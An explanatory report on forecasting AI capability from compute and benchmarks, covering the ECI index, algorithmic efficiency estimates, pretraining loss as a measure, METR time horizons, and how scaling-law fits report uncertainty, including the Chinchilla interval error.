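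Separate abilities can also look like one when the models compared span many years. Suppose two skills both improve over time but are otherwise unrelated. If their shared trend has a standard deviation of 16 points across the models, and each skill has a standard deviation of 10 around it, their correlation is 256/356, or 0.72. Among models released close together, the trend's standard deviation might be only 4 points, and the correlation would fall to 16/116, or 0.14. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about benchmark comparisons that include models from 2019 to 2025, because old and new models rank the same way on almost any test. A single index can therefore summarize long-run progress well but still be a poor guide to which of this year's leading models is better at a given task.

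Some results suggest such differences between developers. In the original ECI fit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. If a developer put extra compute mainly into coding, its gain on the index would depend on which benchmarks Epoch AI had included.

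A four-axis Bayesian version of the index, from August 2026, gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄:

expected score = g_b + (1 − g_b) × σ(a_b1 θ₁ + a_b2 θ₂ + a_b3 θ₃ + a_b4 θ₄ − d_b)

Here g_b is the score from guessing, d_b sets the difficulty, and the four a's are the benchmark's *loadings*, which measure how much it depends on each ability. The four abilities are labeled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (completing long tasks), and legacy question answering. The test-takers include people as well as AI models. A single ability score can't rank both groups sensibly, because most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science questions almost impossible, while many AI models show the opposite pattern.

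This version predicted withheld scores much better than a one-axis version did. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker, and many combinations of abilities and loadings could explain them. Repeated runs found different axes until the researchers added two priors. One required, for example, that experts be at least as able as skilled generalists on every axis. The other made it likely that each new release in a model family would improve on the last, with larger gains after longer gaps. Even with these priors, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently and moved some forecasts by months or years.

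The second prior also makes the four abilities less suitable for measuring progress over time, because it builds in some of the trend. This could also affect a regression on compute, since later models usually use more compute. Nobody had tested current frontier models on the benchmarks that most clearly define the legacy axis, so their positions on that axis come mainly from the priors.

The correlations and the four-axis results are compatible because a large common factor can account for most of the differences between models released years apart, while smaller factors improve predictions on particular tests. If enough models have coding scores, a forecaster interested in coding would probably do better to regress those scores on compute directly.

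### How fast algorithms improve

To separate better methods from greater compute, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the equation

C_m = k × ln(F) + b

where k is the gain from compute, now per natural-log step, and b is the quality of the recipe. The researchers first estimated k within three of Meta's model families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Each has a similar recipe at four sizes, and the average k was 0.168. They then used that value to calculate b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The amount by which better recipes reduce the compute needed for a given capability is

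annual efficiency gain = exp(Δb / k) = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

By this estimate, a developer could match last year's capability with about a sixth of the compute. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 1 to 50 for the factor by which the required compute falls.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency gain per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) |
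| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) |

Most of the range comes from k, which affects the answer in two ways. A smaller k gives compute less credit for past progress, so more of that progress is assigned to recipes and Δb rises. It also means that matching a given improvement in recipe would take more compute. Since Δb = ΔC − k × Δln(F), the formula can be rewritten as

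annual efficiency gain = exp(ΔC / k) / yearly growth factor of compute

Each year, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units on the original scale, and the central estimates imply that compute grew about 4.5-fold. With k at 0.20, 0.168 and 0.12, the formula gives gains of about 3.5-fold, 6-fold and 22-fold. The largest k is less than twice the smallest, but the gains differ sixfold because k is inside an exponential.

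The low end of the full range, 1, comes from the LLaMA 2 interval, and the high end, 50, comes from the LLaMA 3.1 interval. Each interval accounts for uncertainty in how b changed over time but treats that family's k as exact. With only four models per family, k has its own sampling error, so even these intervals may be too narrow.

The researchers don't know why LLaMA 3.1 gives such a low k, and they are more suspicious of it than of the other two. The family used more compute than its predecessors, so returns may diminish at higher compute, as a power law in loss would imply. Training after the main run might also have reduced the differences between the family's model sizes. Three families are too few to tell whether either explanation is right.

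Other choices change the central estimate less. Measuring progress among the models with the highest b instead of the highest capability gave about 9 times a year, with a range from 3 to 40. Including models that learned partly from other models gave about 5 times a year. Both versions still assume that better recipes raise b and do not change k. If a new method works better at larger scale, it changes k too, and no single yearly figure applies to all amounts of compute.

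The uncertainty in k also affects predictions about a particular training run. Using ten times the compute with the same recipe would add 0.28 units if k is LLaMA 3.1's value and 0.46 if it is LLaMA 2's. The smaller gain equals about half a year of recent frontier progress, and the larger equals most of a year.

### Pretraining loss as a measure

Benchmarks become too easy, and different benchmarks reward different strengths. Prediction loss avoids some of these problems because a developer can keep measuring it on the same text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a shared measure of AI progress. He also wanted developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they could monitor AI systems better.

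The measure is *log-perplexity*, which is the average loss per token. OpenAI calculates it for *base models*, which have completed pretraining, the main training run on a large body of text. Pachocki reported about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began producing what he called groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the models gave the correct token a geometric average probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. He expects further major new capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know which ones.

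Loss reflects the quality of the training recipe as well as compute, so plotting capability against loss instead of compute could remove some of the scatter between developers. This would work only if models with the same loss had similar capabilities.

OpenAI's own models are a clear counterexample. The newsletter thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss on OpenAI's graph, although they came out nearly three years apart. Capability grew greatly over that period. On the index's original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5, released before GPT-5.2, scored 2.65, a gap of nearly two years of progress at the frontier's average rate. If the graph is accurate, most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after pretraining, especially training models to reason. Loss then fell steeply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term investment in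 research and compute.

The graph's accuracy depends partly on how OpenAI handled tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the older values may not have been corrected for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict because each contains more text. If one tokenizer averages 4 bytes of text per token and another averages 4.4, a model that predicts the text equally well with either would have a loss per token of 0.90 with the first and 0.99 with the second. This difference is larger than the reported gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it could hide real progress.

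Dividing loss by the amount of text corrects for token length:

bits per byte = loss / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

Both tokenizers in the example then give 0.325. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested this unit for comparisons between companies. Microsoft had tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The companies use the same tokenizer, so this comparison is sound, but most developers don't have access to OpenAI's test data.

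The test data are a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Keeping them out of training helps prevent memorisation, but a model trained on text resembling that code could get a lower loss without being more capable overall. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. The test set is also small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact. Thezvi doubts this but considers it possible.

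Even with ideal test data, the size of an improvement in loss would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows the irreducible loss E of OpenAI's code. If E is 0.3, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 25% of the reducible loss. Under a power law with the exponent of 0.15 used earlier, that would take about 7 times as much compute with an unchanged recipe. If E is 0.6, the same drop removes 48% of the reducible loss and would take about 80 times as much compute.

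A low loss also doesn't guarantee good answers. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers similarly say that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy. The association between lower loss and better mathematics could arise partly because developers improve many things at once. Pachocki acknowledges that it wasn't clear in advance which capabilities would appear at which loss. Almost any impressive new ability could count as a success for his prediction about a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a weakness that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also found in the strong scaling hypothesis.

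Loss is a useful measure of pretraining, particularly within one company that keeps its test data and tokenizer the same. It is less useful as a general measure of capability, because capability can rise while loss stays flat.

### Reasoning training and distillation

Pachocki notes that training a base model to reason at length greatly increases capability without lowering loss. This training also weakens the link between pretraining compute and benchmark scores, because two models with the same base can get different amounts of it and use different amounts of compute per answer. When a model has scores from several test settings, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* keeps the highest. This is a reasonable way to estimate a model's capability, but it favours models that evaluators have tested in more ways or allowed to reason for longer.

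Reasoning training can change the fitted slope as well as the scatter. Suppose it adds 10 points to a model's index score, and the share of reasoning models rises by 30 percentage points with each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Then 3 points of the slope come from reasoning training. A forecaster could give reasoning models their own intercept, but that assumes the gain is the same for every model, whatever the size of its base model.

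The change also affected forecasts over time. The researchers extended the frontier trend from the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. All the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models. The researchers chose the starting date because it came just before the new method, so the error is probably larger than a forecaster would usually see. But a back-test over a period with stable methods could make a trend look more reliable than it is.

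Lasting changes in the trend are hard to detect from the index. The researchers fitted two joined lines to frontier capability and found that growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, several months before reasoning models appeared. This was just below their threshold for an acceleration, which was a doubling of the growth rate. In simulated data with no acceleration, the same method detected one 38% of the time on average, so even a result above the threshold would have been weak evidence.

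*Distillation* also breaks the link between compute and capability. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives the small model abilities that would otherwise have taken much more compute. If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP learns from one trained with 10²⁵, its position on the compute axis reflects only a small part of the computation behind its abilities. Many such models at the low-compute end of a chart would raise that end of the trend line and make its slope too shallow.

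The researchers excluded distilled models from their main estimates for this reason. But developers often don't disclose distillation, and even frontier models may be partly distilled from others. The researchers think OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, for example. Synthetic training text causes a similar problem. Adding the larger model's compute to the smaller model's total isn't a complete solution, because one large model can be distilled into many small ones, and the analyst would have to decide how to divide its compute among them.

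### From the index to real work

Forecasters sometimes convert the index into a *time horizon*, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. A model's 80% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a straight line from the index to the logarithm of the horizon. The fit had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, so the index is a better guide to the horizon than most single benchmarks are. Extending the index's trend gave a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

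METR's horizons are also benchmark results, and the writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that they greatly overstate performance on real work. In November 2026 he compared them with AI companies' figures on tasks their own staff gave to AI. The AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and 9 minutes long at Google. Horizons estimated from ECI were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

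Some of this gap was expected. Naam notes that METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If experts were ten times as fast on OpenAI's tasks, a gap of a factor of about 3.3 would remain.

Failures unrelated to length could account for some of the rest. Suppose a model's success rate is an S-curve in the logarithm of task length, and its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. If 15% of real tasks fail at any length, because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool breaks, the model must succeed on 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall, which makes its 80% horizon five times shorter. If 20% of tasks failed this way, the model couldn't reach 80% at any task length. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for such problems and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions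 much.

A forecaster could easily correct for a constant gap. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the horizon on real work would lag behind the horizon on METR's tasks by about 25 points, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon on real tasks lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. If so, each index point adds less to the horizon on real work than the rule implies, and a forecast will be too high even after correcting for a constant gap.

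Five months of data from one company are limited evidence for such a trend. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since staff might give harder or vaguer work to a model they trust more. This would lower the measured success rate even if the model had improved on every kind of task. Testing successive models on the same sample of real tasks would show how much of the slowdown this explains.

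## How the uncertainty of a fit is reported

One fit can produce intervals of very different widths, depending on what the interval is for and which errors the analyst includes. In a new invented example, a hundred models take a test, and the base-10 logarithms of their compute in FLOP are normally distributed with a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-fitting line gives a score of 40% at 10²⁴ FLOP and rises 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The models' scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 8 points. The forecaster wants to predict scores at 10²⁷ FLOP, three powers of ten above the centre of the data, where the line gives 70%.

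### Several intervals from one line

For the average score of models at a given level of compute,

standard error = s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)² / (n × v))

where s is the scatter, n the number of models, x the log compute of the forecast, and x̄ and v the average and variance of log compute in the data. The first term under the root comes from uncertainty about the line's height. The second comes from uncertainty about its slope, and it grows with distance from the middle of the data. At 10²⁷ FLOP the standard error is 8 × √(0.01 + 0.09), or 2.5 points, so the 95% interval for the average is about ±5 points. A single new model also has its own scatter, which raises the standard deviation to √(2.5² + 8²), or 8.4 points, and widens the interval to ±16.

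If the models are so closely related that their effective sample size is only 18, as in the earlier example of ten families, these intervals widen to about ±12 and ±20. The table also shows the results of allowing the fitted line to curve.

| Forecast at 10²⁷ FLOP | 100 independent models | Effective sample of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, straight line | 65% to 75% | 58% to 82% |
| One new model, straight line | 54% to 86% | 50% to 90% |
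| Average score, bend allowed | 60% to 80% | 46% to 94% |
| One new model, bend allowed | 51% to 89% | 41% to 99% |

To allow a bend, let x be the number of tenfold steps above 10²⁴ FLOP and fit

score = 40 + 10x + d × (x² − 1)

Suppose the best fit is a straight line, with d exactly zero. The standard error of d is s/√(2n), which is 0.57 for 100 independent models and 1.33 for an effective sample of 18. The data therefore can't exclude values of d up to about 1.1 and 2.6, respectively, in either direction. At 10²⁷ FLOP, x² − 1 is 8, so these bends would move the expected score by 9 and 21 points. The larger shift puts the average model at 49% or 91%, just outside even the widest straight-line interval. If the true average were 49%, more than half of new models would score below the bottom of that nominal 95% interval.

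None of the four straight-line intervals accounts for this, because they all assume a straight line. A forecaster could reasonably doubt a d of −2.6 because it would make scores fall beyond about 10²⁶ FLOP, but that doubt relies on outside knowledge about scaling, since these scores can't rule the bend out. Even a curve that keeps rising and levels off only at 10²⁷ FLOP gives 57%, which is below the 58% to 82% interval for the average.

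### What each method captures

An ordinary standard error measures how much an estimate would vary between samples, assuming that the curve has the right shape and the models are independent. A *bootstrap* estimates this variation by simulation instead of with a formula. The analyst randomly draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with some entries repeated and others missing, then refits the curve, and does this thousands of times. The spread of the refitted values gives a confidence interval.

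The estimated uncertainty depends on whether the analyst resamples questions, models or families. Resampling questions measures noise from the choice of test items. If that noise were 3.5 points per model and independent between models, the slope's standard error would be only about 0.35 points. Resampling models would give about 0.8, because it also captures differences between recipes. Resampling whole families, which keeps related models together, would give about 1.9 in the example with an effective sample of 18, but this estimate would be rough with only ten families.

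These bootstraps show how much the curve could move, but a prediction interval must also include the scatter of new models around it. Bryant and Liu recommend *conformal prediction* for this. In its simplest form, the analyst withholds some runs from the fit, measures the prediction error on each, and extends the interval on either side of a new prediction by the distance that covers 95% of those errors. The errors don't have to be normally distributed, but new runs do have to resemble the withheld ones, so errors at 10²⁵ FLOP may be a poor guide to errors at 10²⁷.

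A single Bayesian credible interval can include scatter, family differences and a bend, but only if the analyst puts all three in the model. Its width also depends on the priors. With an effective sample of 18, the prior N(0, 1²) for d lowers the posterior standard deviation of d from 1.33 to 0.8. The bend then moves the forecast by up to about 13 points instead of 21, entirely because of the prior.

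Errors in the compute estimates can shift the forecast as well as widen its interval. If the estimates have a reliability of 0.8, the true slope in the example is 12.5 points. A developer who knows that a planned run will use exactly 10²⁷ FLOP should then expect about 78%, which is above the 65% to 75% interval. If the new model's compute is only an estimate with the same kind of error as the rest, 70% is still the right forecast on average.

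Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested how different kinds of input error affect the fit to the training runs behind Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla paper. Random noise in the parameter counts mainly widened the uncertainty in the fitted constants. Adding the same number to every model's parameter count, or subtracting it, changed the fitted trend, moving the exponent α from 0.20 to 0.48 across the range they tried. That range was extreme, since at its ends the number was almost as large as the smallest model's parameter count. The actual ambiguity over parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper, which reached 15%, barely affected the results.

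An analyst can include uncertainty about the curve's shape by reporting the forecast from each plausible curve or by averaging the forecasts, weighted by posterior probability. To compare curves, the analyst should fit each one to the same resampled data. On one set of withheld high-compute runs, Bryant and Liu's formula had a median error of 1.4%, with a 95% range from 0.5% to 9.1%. The next-best formula had a median error of 2.4%, with a range from 0.8% to 5.5%. The second range lies within the first, but when both formulas were fitted to the same resample, Bryant and Liu's was more accurate 69% of the time. This is some evidence for their formula, but not enough to justify ignoring the other.

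A back-test can check the intervals by comparing the share of withheld models that fall inside them with the stated rate. If 95% intervals are accurate, about one of 20 independent models should fall outside, and four or more would do so only 1.6% of the time. But if the intervals actually cover 80%, four or more would fall outside only 59% of the time, so a back-test on 20 models could easily fail to detect the problem. An analyst should also report the intervals' width, because intervals too wide to be useful would pass the test.

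*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses neural networks to predict a model's accuracy on downstream tasks later in its training run, and checks how often the outcomes fall within the prediction intervals. Intervals from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain 80% of outcomes. They contained 74.6% for one version and 77.6% for another, so they were slightly too narrow. The check only covers predictions within training runs, which are easier than forecasts for a new developer's model at much higher compute.

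### The Chinchilla interval

In a well-documented case, Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval that was far too narrow in their work on Chinchilla. They estimated the exponent a in N ∝ C^a, which describes how fast the best number of parameters N grows with compute C. In one of their three methods, they fitted the standard loss formula, calculated a = β/(α + β), and reported an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455.

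Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this estimate. They reconstructed 245 training runs from a chart in the original paper, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. They excluded five runs with very little text per parameter, which the formula fitted badly, and refitted the formula to the other 240, which gave an a of 0.513. They estimated a standard error of 0.018 from 4,000 bootstrap samples of the runs, so an 80% interval would be about 0.05 wide (2 × 1.28 × 0.018), roughly 50 times the width originally reported.

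They then calculated how many training runs would justify the original interval. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower needs 50², or 2,500, times as many runs. That comes to about 600,000, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues probably had between 400 and 500. The exact total depends on rounding, but any reasonable estimate is in the hundreds of thousands. The calculation showed that the interval was implausibly narrow before anyone knew the cause.

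After the first version of the replication appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author of the Chinchilla paper, explained that the team had averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Their optimiser, the program that searches for the best constants, stops when further improvements look negligible. Averaging made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the optimiser stopped too early. The same thing happened in each bootstrap refit, so the constants barely moved from their starting values, and the team's interval reflected this lack of movement instead of the uncertainty in the data.

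The paper also rounded β to 0.28, although its source files contained the more precise value 0.2849. For a model trained on 10¹¹ tokens, using the rounded value makes the data term of the loss about 13% too large. This explained most of the poor fit that Besiroglu and colleagues had first noticed. Even with the precise values, the original constants fitted the reconstructed data significantly worse than the new ones.

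The correction also affected advice on how much data to train on. For a model like Chinchilla, the original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter. The refitted constants implied about 20, which matches the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used and is in line with their other two methods. But for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the new fit was compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, so it gave developers much less guidance at that scale than the original interval suggested.

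The replication's results are also uncertain. Including the five excluded runs, about 2% of the data, nearly doubled the standard error of a, from 0.018 to 0.032. The Shape of Code blog post *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) also reported errors in how the replication team had extracted the data points.

Those errors are unlikely to explain the wider interval. In *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, Sun and Xiao (2026) recovered 115 points from a different chart in the Chinchilla paper, using software that reads coordinates directly from the graphics file. They estimated a at about 0.50, with an interval 0.045 wide. Both analyses use Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, so the result confirms the reading of the data but adds no new training runs. Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the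 same solution. The starting point should have mattered little if each refit had run to its best fit, so this result is consistent with Borgeaud's explanation.

The main conclusion of the Chinchilla paper still holds, since an exponent a near 0.5 means that parameters and training text should grow at about the same rate. The error was in the reported precision of that exponent.

### METR's modelling choices

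METR examined its own time-horizon estimates in a March 2026 note. METR plots time horizons against release date instead of compute, but it also has to choose a curve and decide which uncertainties to include. For each AI model, it fits an S-curve to success rates at different task lengths. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

The data come from about 230 tasks in 80 families, and each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR's bootstrap resamples families, then tasks within them, then attempts. The resulting intervals often extend a factor of 2 above and below the estimate. They include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which METR considers the most important source. They don't include uncertainty about whether an S-curve is the right shape or about the estimated task lengths.

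The note came after METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method. A penalty had made the curves too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The note then tested other choices, mainly for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

| Change | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| One common steepness for all models | About 8 h 20 min |
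| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Correction for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks and the length correction | 5 h 20 min |

The choice of curve matters because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The standard S-curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them make the fitted curve shallower, which can raise the 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its measured performance. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

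METR compared the curves by withholding one task family at a time and predicting its results. Curves with the same steepness for every model predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate steepness for each model adds more noise than information. This result supports a lower horizon for Opus 4.6, but there were few long tasks to test the part of the curve that matters most.

Leaving out public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of long AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor, which shows how much a few long tasks can affect the estimate. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were legitimate.

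Errors in task length are harder to correct. METR estimated that 80% of individual human completion times were within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. The factor was 4 for lengths that staff had to estimate because there was no usable human time. To measure the effect of these errors, METR used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extended that relationship back to zero noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. Capping all task lengths at 8 hours lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

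METR concluded that reasonable choices generally left the estimates inside its published intervals. A factor of 2 either side of 12 hours is a range of 6 to 24 hours, and each change in the table, made alone, gives an estimate within it. Combining two of them gives 5 hours 20 minutes, slightly below the range. Most of the changes also lowered the 50% horizon, so they are a reason to lower the central estimate as well as to keep the interval wide.

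Several changes affected recent models more than older ones, which would make growth look slower. If horizons double every four months, lowering only the newest model's horizon by 36% would put it about two and a half months behind its previous position on the trend. METR also runs the bootstrap separately for each model, although all the models attempt tasks from the same suite. An unusual set of long tasks could therefore shift several recent models' horizons in the same direction, and an analyst who combined the intervals as if they were independent would misjudge the uncertainty in the trend.

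### What scaling papers report and omit

Readers often don't have enough information to repeat checks like these. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) reviewed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted a formula to their results. Only 28 described how they fitted the formula, 19 supplied analysis code and 17 provided scores or saved models. Fifteen didn't explain how they counted parameters or compute. Most of the papers that gave the number of data points used fewer than 50. Most of the 51 didn't report testing their formula in any meaningful way. Those that did mainly checked the formula's predictions for models a few orders of magnitude larger, and only a handful used confidence intervals or measures of fit.

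Li and colleagues also refitted several datasets to see which details mattered. Removing the largest models from their own data greatly changed the predicted best balance of parameters and text. Leaving one group of parameters out of the count substantially changed the fit to another dataset, especially when they extended it to larger scales. On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, they started the optimiser from Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants and it barely moved from them, but a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. A bootstrap that repeats the same poor search on each resample would not reveal that the search had missed a better fit.

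*How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), another survey, also warns that the optimiser, the measure of error, the starting values and the validation method can significantly affect a study's conclusions. Ordinary confidence intervals rarely account for these choices, so an analyst needs to try several options and report how much the forecast changes.

Some recent work treats the uncertainty of a scaling law as part of the prediction. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises earlier methods for giving only a single curve when developers rely on the result to decide whether to use more compute. It uses a network trained to extrapolate curves drawn from a prior. The network's uncertainty estimates were better than those of more conventional Bayesian methods on many real scaling curves. Like forecasts based on any prior, its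 forecasts could be wrong if real curves have shapes that the prior makes very unlikely.

*Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2025) applies a hierarchical model to collections of at most 30 learning curves, which show how performance changes with training or data. The method predicts the curves of models that nobody has trained, adds them to the observed ones and fits a power law. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible power laws. The range reflects uncertainty about the missing runs, but every one of these power laws is a straight line on log-log axes. Schram and colleagues note that the line also depends on which compute range and learning curves are included.

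*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives 95% prediction intervals for scores on two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and nearly all of the intervals contained the observed scores. Most of their width came from scatter, the variation between scores that remains even when the curve is known, and much less came from uncertainty about the curve. The invented fit shows the same pattern with 100 independent models, where scatter contributes 8 points and uncertainty about the line contributes only 2.5. The balance could change for a forecast that goes further beyond the data or allows the curve to bend.

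### Judging a published fit

To judge a published fit, a reader needs to know:

- how many models and separate families it includes, and how the result changes without unusual ones;
- the range of compute in the data, how accurate the compute figures are, and how far the forecast goes beyond them;
- the scatter around the curve, in the same units as the score;
- whether each interval is for the slope, the average or one new model, and what the analyst resampled or assumed to calculate it;
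- what other curves that fit about as well predict at the same compute;
- how often the intervals contained the scores of withheld models with more compute;
- where to find the data, the code and the unrounded constants.
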